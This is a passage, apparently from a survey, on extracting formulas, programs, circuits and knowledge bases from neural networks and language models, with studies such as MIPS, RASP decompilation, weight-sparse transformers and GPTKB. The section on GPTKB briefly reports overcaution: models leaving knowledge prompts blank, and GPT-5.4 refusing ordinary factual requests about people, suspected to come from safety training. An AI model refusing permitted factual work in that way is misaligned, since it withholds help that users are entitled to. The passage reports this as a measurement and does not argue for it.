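An extracted automaton shows which states a network passes through, but not the arithmetic that takes it from one state to the next. Researchers can sometimes recover this arithmetic as formulas or code by studying the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. So far, this has worked for small networks, networks trained to be easy to read, and small parts of larger networks.

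### Force laws from a graph network

*Symbolic regression* is a search for a formula that fits a set of data. A typical program starts with random formulas, recombines the best ones, and favours those that are both short and accurate. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search soon becomes impractical as variables are added.

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) made the search for formulas easier by training a neural network first and then fitting formulas to its parts. Suppose a law applies one function to the result of another, and each function has a billion candidates. Searching for both at once means considering 10^18 pairs. A trained network supplies the values passed from one function to the other, so software can search for each function separately,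 among two billion candidates in all.

Their network, a *graph network*, predicts how particles move. For each pair of particles, it computes a "message", a list of numbers based on properties such as position, mass and charge. It adds up the messages that reach a particle and uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But the network is trained only to predict accelerations correctly, so the messages don't have to represent forces.

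How well the messages matched the true forces depended on their size. When each message had 100 numbers, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the most active numbers. When each had only two or three, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, the forces explained at least 94.7%. Another version kept all 100 numbers but added a training penalty that pushed most of them towards zero. It did almost as well for springs and for forces like gravity, but the forces explained less than 1% of the variation for electrically charged particles.

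The researchers then fitted formulas to the messages. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the software returned

message ≈ 0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy − (0.60·Δx + 1.37·Δy)/r − 0.0025

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, and r is the direct distance. Apart from small errors, the first number in the message equals (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy) × (1 − 1/r). If the particles lie side by side, Δx equals r and Δy is 0, so the number is 0.60 × (r − 1). It is zero when r is 1, the spring's natural length, and grows in proportion to the stretch, as a spring's force should. This number mixes the horizontal and vertical forces, but the network can separate them using the second number in the message.

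Cranmer and colleagues recovered many, but not all, of the force laws this way. A variant that learned energies instead of forces also gave the correct form for charged particles.

### A formula for dark matter

In these tests, the researchers already knew the laws. They also tried a problem with no known exact formula, using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each halo, based on the halos around it. The extracted formula was

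density excess = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃·M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆·dⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. Heavy, nearby neighbours contribute most. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula designed by hand.

To test the formula on unfamiliar conditions, the researchers removed the densest 20% of halos from the data and repeated the whole process. They obtained a formula of the same form, with these average errors:

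| Model | Halos used in training | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos, but its error more than doubled on the denser ones, while the formula's barely changed. This makes the formula a better model of dark matter but a poor description of the network. The gap between their errors on the denser halos was 0.053, so their predictions must have differed by at least that much on average. The researchers had also fitted the formula's constants to the original data instead of the network's outputs. In Zhou's terms, the formula was extracted *using* a network rather than *for* one.

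### From a recurrent network to Python

MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opening the AI black box*, produces whole programs. It works mainly with recurrent networks and runs without human help:

1. **Train.** MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly in tests.
2. **Simplify.** Many sets of weights compute the same thing, because a network can store a rotated or stretched version of its state as long as later weights reverse the change. MIPS converts the weights to a standard form with many zeros, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
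3. **Find discrete states.** MIPS collects the state vectors from many runs and checks whether they form a few tight clusters or a regular grid.
4. **Fit formulas.** It replaces each vector with bits or whole numbers, lists how they change with each input, and searches for the shortest formula that matches the list.
5. **Write the program.** It inserts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the inputs.

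Step 3 is easiest to see when the state is a single number. If the observed states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. Each state is therefore 1.5 × n + 0.2, where n is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and these are the whole numbers the network has stored.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the state vectors formed four clusters, which is enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning the bit pairs to the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. Its central lines are:

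`next_a = b ^ c ^ d`

`next_b = b+c+d>1`

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, b is the carry and a is the digit of the answer. The sign "^" gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the program first reads 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0, adds the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again. The last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 100, which is 4. Schoolchildren use the same method to add decimal numbers.

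The simplification step makes the programs easier to read. Without it, the program for summing the last five numbers in a list contained lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and obtained a program with perfect accuracy for 32. They had dropped any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 are failures of extraction. The successes include simulations of gravity and springs, but 13 of the 32 tasks require only copying a number from the list or adding up the last few.

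MIPS failed for two main reasons. In some networks, noise blurred the grid, so a few entries in the list of changes were wrong and no simple formula matched them all. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities instead of discrete states, for instance to find the most common number in a list. The search over clusters also grows quickly, from 24 assignments for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may help explain why MIPS could handle the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

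The researchers also used the Dafny verifier to prove that the addition program is correct for all binary numbers, not only those in the tests. As with the Pong tree, the proof doesn't cover the original network.

### Turning a transformer into a program

RASP is a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging their contents. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer's design so that software could convert the trained model into code. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues worked with ordinary small transformers that had already been trained.

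Their method first translates the whole transformer into a program in a dialect of RASP. The program starts with two readable variables, the symbol at each position and the position itself. Each attention head, a unit that gathers information from earlier positions, produces a new version of every variable it receives. The program behaves exactly like the transformer if a fixed multiplication can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations according to their spread. Huang and colleagues found that this tends to hold approximately for the models the method suits.

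The resulting program is far too long to read. A layer with h heads turns v variables into v × (1 + h) + 1. For a model with four heads per layer, the two starting variables become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. By the same calculation, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 49 trillion variables.

The method therefore prunes the program in stages, keeping only the parts that affect the answer. It also tries to replace tables of learned numbers with simple operations, such as "select positions with the same symbol". The researchers accept the result if it matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. This is a strict test of fidelity because one wrong prediction in a sequence counts as a mismatch. A program that agreed with the transformer 99% of the time at each of 20 positions, with independent errors, would match on only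 82% of sequences.

One program finds the most common symbol in a sequence. It averages the symbols by giving equal attention to every position, then outputs the one with the largest share. For "a b a a b", the average is 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, so it outputs a. Other programs copy a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and repeating what followed it, or check brackets by counting them.

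Huang and colleagues often found short programs for transformers that could handle sequences longer than those in their training data. The method failed for transformers that could not, and the researchers suggest that these models use more tangled mechanisms. A failed extraction can therefore be a warning sign about a model, but it also means the method does not explain the models that most need explaining.

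### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) attempted a more limited description of GPT-2 small. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it. Friedman and colleagues instead looked for rules that predict when a feature is active, based on how each attention head combines the features it receives.

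They found three kinds of rule:

- *Skip-gram rules* require one word followed later by another. One feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- *Absence rules* involve a word that suppresses the feature. One feature responds to the ends of web addresses, unless the text contains "twitter".
- *Counting rules* depend on how often a word appears. One feature becomes more active when "games" occurs several times.

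More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an absence rule, which someone reading examples would easily miss. For example, nothing in the texts that activate the web-address feature shows that "twitter" would suppress it.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though they worked less well in later layers. The test was easier than normal use because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. The rules also don't describe how later layers use the features. The researchers sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads, so at 100 rules per feature, describing this sample alone would take about 1.44 million rules.

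### Transformers with very few connections

Researchers can also change how a network is trained so that its internals are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

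They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. At equal loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with similar overall ability. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance, so the model depends on these units.

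The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. At the opening mark, one unit indicates a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. Longer text dilutes this average, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. A reader can therefore predict without any testing that the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. The researchers could also fool it by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before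 the list. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed on long lists too.

This is stronger evidence for an explanation than a high fidelity score, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it. But the researchers explained only three of the 20 tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their explanation of the third task, tracking a variable's type, is partial. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

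Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of leading models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

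### What single neurons mean

For several years, most researchers believed that the neurons of ordinary models lack clear meanings. If they had clear meanings, researchers might not need special training or autoencoders. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated things, such as a neuron in one image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, which Sawant and Krejčí repeat, is *superposition*: a network has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

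Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that descriptions based on neurons can be as compact as those based on autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early examples. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Apparent mixtures often turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself",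 which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more measurements on a related model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish active passages from random text, which is easy to rule out for a neuron about, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron's strong activations word by word. Substituting these for the real ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

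*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron is active in two seemingly unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both, since the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented related concepts.

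These results weaken the claim that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, although they don't all measure the same thing. A neuron that is active for two unrelated topics but adds the same word both times counts as mixed if judged by what activates it, and as clean if judged by what it adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

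The main difficulty is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they tested, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token (a piece of text) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

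Even 286,000 correct descriptions would not amount to a program. In the bracket circuit, a reader who knew only that one unit stands for "nesting depth" would not have predicted the failure on long lists without also knowing that the model computes the depth as an average. Similarly, a reader who knew the names "carry" and "digit" would still need the two formulas that connect them to know how to add.

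### How much behaviour the recovered forms reproduce

The best results so far come from tasks with a narrow, well-defined answer:

| Recovered form | Tasks | Share of behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs (Michaud and colleagues) | 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers | All test cases on 32 tasks, no working program for 30 |
| RASP programs (Huang and colleagues) | Copying, counting and similar tasks | At least 90% of sequences where extraction succeeds |
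| Sparse circuits (Gao and colleagues) | 20 two-way choices in Python code | About 86% typical probability for the right answer |
| Attention rules (Friedman and colleagues) | Predicting when features in GPT-2 small are active | Most features, with about 100 rules each |

Only the RASP figure measures fidelity in the usual sense of agreement with the full model's answers. The figure for sparse circuits measures agreement with the right answer, and the attention rules predict internal features, not the words that GPT-2 produces. None of these methods has yielded a readable program for a language model's behaviour on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even if their method worked at that scale. They also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

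## Language models that write knowledge bases, logic and code

With suitable prompts, a language model can also write explicit knowledge itself, such as facts for a database, formulas for a logic solver, proofs, or computer programs. Researchers don't need access to its weights or activations, so the approach works on models of any size, including those that companies offer only over the internet.

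That a language model's output is correct, that people can understand it, and that it reflects what the model has learned are three separate claims. Suppose a model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" for a database but answers "Sydney" in a multiple-choice quiz. The database sentence is correct and easy to understand, but it is a poor account of what the model has learned.

### Commonsense from GPT-3

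*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) was an early large-scale attempt to have a language model write statements about the causes and effects of everyday events, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". Each statement is a *triple* of an event, a relation and an inference.

The researchers showed GPT-3 small batches of human-written events, and it generated 165,000 new ones. They then asked it for ten inferences per event for each of seven relations, such as what the person in the event needed to do beforehand or what might get in the way. After removing duplicates, they had 6.46 million triples. They estimate the cost at $6,000, compared with $40,000 for a collection of about 600,000 human-written triples.

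Human raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's triples and 86.8% of those written by people. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected ratings of 10,000 triples and trained a second network, the critic, to predict which ones people would reject. At its strictest setting, the critic kept 2.5 million triples, of which raters accepted 96.4%. These figures imply that it removed about 1.3 million bad triples and about 2.7 million good ones.

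A much smaller network trained on the filtered triples then outperformed GPT-3 at the same task. Raters accepted 87.5% of its inferences, compared with 73.3% of GPT-3's and 81.5% of those from a same-sized network trained on the human collection.

The critic makes the collection a more accurate description of the world but a less accurate one of GPT-3, because it filters out GPT-3's mistakes. It removes triples such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt", which anyone studying how GPT-3 handles cause and effect would want to keep. This is Zhou's distinction between using a network to find good rules and describing the network itself.

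### Asking a model for everything it knows

West and colleagues chose the relations in advance. GPTKB, a project led from Dresden, lets the model choose them. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started from a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and repeated a short procedure:

1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about the subject, as triples such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
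2. Ask the model which of the objects are names of particular things, like MIT, and which are plain values, like a date.
3. Put each new name back into step 1 as a subject.

The search reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for famous subjects and 5 to 10 for obscure ones, and told the model to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. The model returned an empty list for half of the 5.8 million subjects. Afterwards the researchers merged relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

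A database of this kind can answer questions that the model answers badly. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many people it had information about. They got no usable number, but the second version of GPTKB, built from GPT-4.1, lists 1,200,692 people. ChatGPT also guessed that it had more information about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the database has 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one.

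GPTKB 2.0, the newest large version, addresses a weakness of the first two, which identified entities by name alone. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) give each entity a number and a short description. Suppose the database already contains Munich, described as the capital of Bavaria, and the model then lists "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The system gives a model the new triple and the most similar existing entries. Because a city can't be an actor's work, the model should classify this "Munich" as a new entity, and the system then creates a separate entry for the film. Later prompts for facts about the film include its description, so that the answers aren't about the city.

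A query for Eurozone members returned 365 results when the database identified entities by name alone, and 30 once the entities were numbered. The true number is 21, and the researchers attribute the excess partly to confusion between countries and their governments.

### How accurate the facts are

| Version | Source model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31% |
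| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 92.8% |

A language model checked a sample of triples from each version of GPTKB against web search results. In the first version's sample, it found 61% plausible but unconfirmed and 7% false. GPTKB 2.0 took 70 days to build. People also checked 200 of its triples and found 94.5% true and 2% false. If that 2% holds for the whole database, it contains about 770,000 false triples.

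Much of the improvement from 75% to 92.8% seems to come from making clear what each triple is about. The judge for GPTKB 2.0 could read a description of each subject, which earlier versions lacked. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, repeated the test without the descriptions, and the share of triples judged true fell to 80.0%. The descriptions are still a real improvement, because a person reading the database would face the same ambiguity without them.

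Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from v1.5 that they could not verify as correct. In 32, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually related to the right one. For example, the model assigned William McKinley to the wrong congressional district in Ohio. Nine had non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure subjects, and the other nine had odd relations, probably because the merging step had combined two different relations.

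Consistency is a bigger problem. If Ann is Bob's spouse, Bob is Ann's, but in the first version only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples (about 2.5%) had a matching triple in the other direction. In v1.5, 16% did. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name 9% of the time, returned nothing 13% of the time, and made up an answer the other 78%. Most of the gaps therefore come from the model itself, not from an incomplete search.

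A database can repair all of them with one rule: if X is the spouse of Y, then Y is the spouse of X. The repaired database would be more accurate and consistent, but it would contain facts that GPT-4.1 fails to give when asked.

### Whether the facts are what the model knows

Repeating a request is a useful test of the facts a language model produces. Hu and colleagues asked a model for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 facts in each of 52 runs and about 38 in each of 32 others. Together, the 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples, although some stated the same fact in other words.

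Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole searches on narrow topics. Ten runs on ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini each ended after about three hours with similar numbers of entities. Only about a third of the names matched exactly between any two runs, though 58% had a very close match. Searches with other settings never finished. In Italian, the model kept generating longer names for the same thing, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The researchers stopped Llama 4 Scout after four days, when its search on Babylon had produced 2.5 million triples, including facts about Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947.

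The database also depends on how readily a model answers. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the GPTKB prompt for randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects and compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and the web. No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. Some omissions were due to caution. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 subjects blank at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest, and its share of the reference facts rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of safety training.

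Models also make the opposite error and write facts about subjects that do not exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, including an underground railway in Dresden, for which the right answer is an empty list. GPT-5.4 wrote facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. In the database, a triple that a model invents in one run looks the same as one that it would give in every run.

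A deeper objection is that a model may not hold a fact in one place at all. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B, throughout its training on the same facts in several formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model drew on a single store, a fact it could give in one format should be available in every other format it had learned to handle, but in 47.9% of the cases they could test, it was not.

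They then searched trained models for small groups of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries, switching off such a group reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, but reduced accuracy in other formats and on other facts by at most 8%. The triple (France, official language, French) may therefore stand for several separate abilities, and it doesn't show which ones the model has. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may store facts differently.

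For these reasons, Hu and colleagues call GPTKB 2.0 an approximation of the model's beliefs. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes the output of such a search as a lower bound on what a model holds. Its tool lets anyone run the search on a model and topic of their choice, so users can compare models or languages. For example, Gemma 4 produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

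### Translating a question for a solver

A database stores facts but does little reasoning. Other systems use a language model to translate a question into formal statements and a solver to work out the answer. Belle and Marcus cite Logic-LM, from 2023, as an example and see the approach as a remedy for made-up answers, particularly in mathematics and puzzles. In a simpler case, ChatGPT's link to Wolfram Alpha turns a question about the distance between Chicago and Tokyo into a lookup.

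The solver's reasoning is reliable, but it applies only to the statements it receives. Consider this question:

*Visitors may enter the laboratory only if they have a badge. Ana has a badge. May Ana enter?*

The text doesn't settle the matter, because there may be other requirements. A model that reads "only if" as "if" would write:

`badge(X) → enter(X)`

`badge(ana)`

The solver correctly derives `enter(ana)` and answers yes. The right translation of the first sentence is `enter(X) → badge(X)`, which doesn't determine whether Ana may enter. A solver can reject a formula with a missing bracket or report that two formulas contradict each other, but it can't detect this error because both translations are well formed and consistent.

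A second question would expose the error. If Ben has no badge, the right formula implies that he may not enter, while the wrong one does not determine whether he may. A person who can read logic could also spot the mistake by comparing the sentence with the formula. This is an advantage over the vertical designs described earlier, where nobody can read the step from pixels to concepts.

Translation errors can be much more common than tests of the separate parts suggest. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh studied a well-known set of competition problems, each written both in words and in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Published systems had translated 97% of the problems successfully and proved 69% of the formal versions. If those rates were independent, a combined system should solve about 67%, but the best combination solved about 36%. They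 found that the worded and formal versions of more than half the problems didn't match, so a system could prove the formal version without solving the problem in words. After they corrected the set, the best combination solved 70%.

The GPTKB studies measure a narrower kind of translation, from a name to the symbol that stands for it. In GPTKB 2.0, 9% of the sampled merges between different names were wrong. In GPTKB Studio, which Giordano and colleagues tested mainly with smaller open models, 22% of merges into an existing entity were wrong. One run merged "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", into the entry for Shamash, a specific sun god. Any query about Shamash would then return facts about sun gods in general, even if the database software worked correctly.

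GPTKB 2.0 also accepts questions in plain English. For "What is Budapest known for?", a program driven by a language model finds the entry for Budapest and the relation "notableFor", then writes a database query. The website shows the query and each step that led to it, which helps users check the translation only if they know that "notableFor" is the right choice among 207,633 relations.

### Proofs that a checker tests

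In AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, both from Google DeepMind, the language model mainly proposes proof steps. Belle and Marcus count both systems as neuro-symbolic.

AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts. If this doesn't include the goal, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again. In a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two triangles with sides of the same lengths, and the engine can then show that the angles match.

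AlphaProof works on a wider range of mathematics. Its language model guides a search through possible proofs written in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

A poor suggestion wastes time in these systems, but it can't make a false statement pass as proved. That is a stronger guarantee than a vertical design such as DeepProbLog offers, because there the network supplies the premises and a misread digit leads to a wrong sum. The remaining weak point is the formal statement of the problem. People translated the problems into formal language before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

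A mathematician who wants to rely on a theorem that a model has proved in Lean can run the checker and read the theorem's formal statement without following the proof.

Proof checkers can also check proofs about software, but these proofs take people a long time to write. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel.

Each proof covers only the property someone wrote down. For example, a proof may show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof doesn't cover longer inputs or show that the program computes the right results.

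A checked proof supports only the claim of correctness. It may run to thousands of lines that nobody has read, so it may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. It also reveals little about the model, which may have failed many times before producing the proof and could still make a mistake when explaining the same argument in words.

### Programs that run without the model

A language model can also write a program that takes over a task. It can write the program from a description of the task and some examples, whereas the programmatic policies described earlier imitate a trained network.

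A language model can write a *world model*, a program that predicts the result of each action. For noughts and crosses, the program would list the free squares, place a mark in the chosen one and check for three in a row. A separate search program can then try sequences of moves in the world model and choose the most promising, without using the language model again.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game in plain English and some records of play, and had it write a world model of the game in Python. They tested ten board and card games, four of which they had invented so that no model could have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, a player that used the program to search for moves matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly.

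This compares two ways of playing, and the search accounts for some of the advantage. A person who looks 20 moves ahead with a computer would also beat one who plays by intuition. The program makes the search possible by specifying exactly which moves are legal. If the program leaves out a rule, the search will use the wrong rules, but someone can inspect the code and add the missing one.

The program describes the game, not the model that wrote it. Language models that choose moves directly often make illegal ones, even if they can write down the rules correctly, so someone who used the Python code to predict how Gemini would play would expect it to play better than it does. If the program itself plays, however, the code describes the player exactly.

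### Whether a code interpreter makes a system neuro-symbolic

Many chatbots now write short programs and run them while answering a question. Belle and Marcus count this as neuro-symbolic and complain that developers don't always acknowledge it, which leads people to credit the language model with reasoning that the interpreter did. They leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula.

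d'Avila Garcez draws the line elsewhere. A language model on its own doesn't qualify, as described earlier, and neither does a neural network that happens to be written in Python. But when a language model generates a program and the system runs it, the combination qualifies, because the output is now something that a machine can manipulate by fixed rules. d'Avila Garcez traces the safety worries about AI agents to the running of code that has no formal semantics, meaning no precise account of what it will do.

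A chatbot that runs code is closest to the last of Kautz's six types, a neural system that can call on a symbolic reasoner inside it. The chatbot fits this type if a code interpreter counts as a symbolic reasoner, which Belle and Marcus leave open.

Someone who relies on the answer needs to know which tool produced it. A SAT solver that reports no solution to a formula has ruled out every possible combination of values, whereas a Python program that tries a thousand combinations without finding a solution has ruled out only those thousand. Both leave an exact record of what the computer did, but whether that record answers the user's question depends on the formula or program that the language model wrote.

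## Whether to convert a model into explicit knowledge before deployment

In the 1990s, a project based in Pittsburgh trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, including a neural network with about 600 weights and a set of if–then rules. The researchers trained the models on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352.

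The rules were easy to read. One, from Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, classifies patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. Another surprised the researchers by giving pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

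Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die if sent home, while 11% of all patients die. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk matches the hospital records, so no test on those records will expose the problem. But doctors who used the model to decide whom to send home would pick the asthmatic patients, and four times as many of them would die.

The researchers were sure that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, since pregnant women may receive especially intensive treatment too. They chose logistic regression instead, which adds up weighted risk factors. That model had made the same mistake about asthma,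 but they could correct it by changing one weight.

How much accuracy was lost by choosing logistic regression over the neural network depended on the data. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. On one dataset, that chance was 86% for the network and 77% for logistic regression. On the data that Cooper and colleagues used, the gap was about two percentage points.

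### The argument and its premises

The case suggests a general policy of converting a trained network into explicit knowledge, looking for faults in it, and only then putting a system into use. The argument for this policy has four premises:

1. People or software can write down what the network knows.
2. The written version is faithful wherever a mistake would matter.
3. People or verification software can find the faults in it.
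4. The system in use is either the written version or a network that has to stay within it.

The pneumonia case supports the premise that people can find faults, since the researchers questioned the asthma rule as soon as they saw it. It provides no evidence about faithful extraction, because a separate program, not the network, learned the rule from the same patient records. The case therefore supports readable models in general, whether researchers extract them from a network or learn them directly from data.

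### Correcting the network, replacing it or modelling the world

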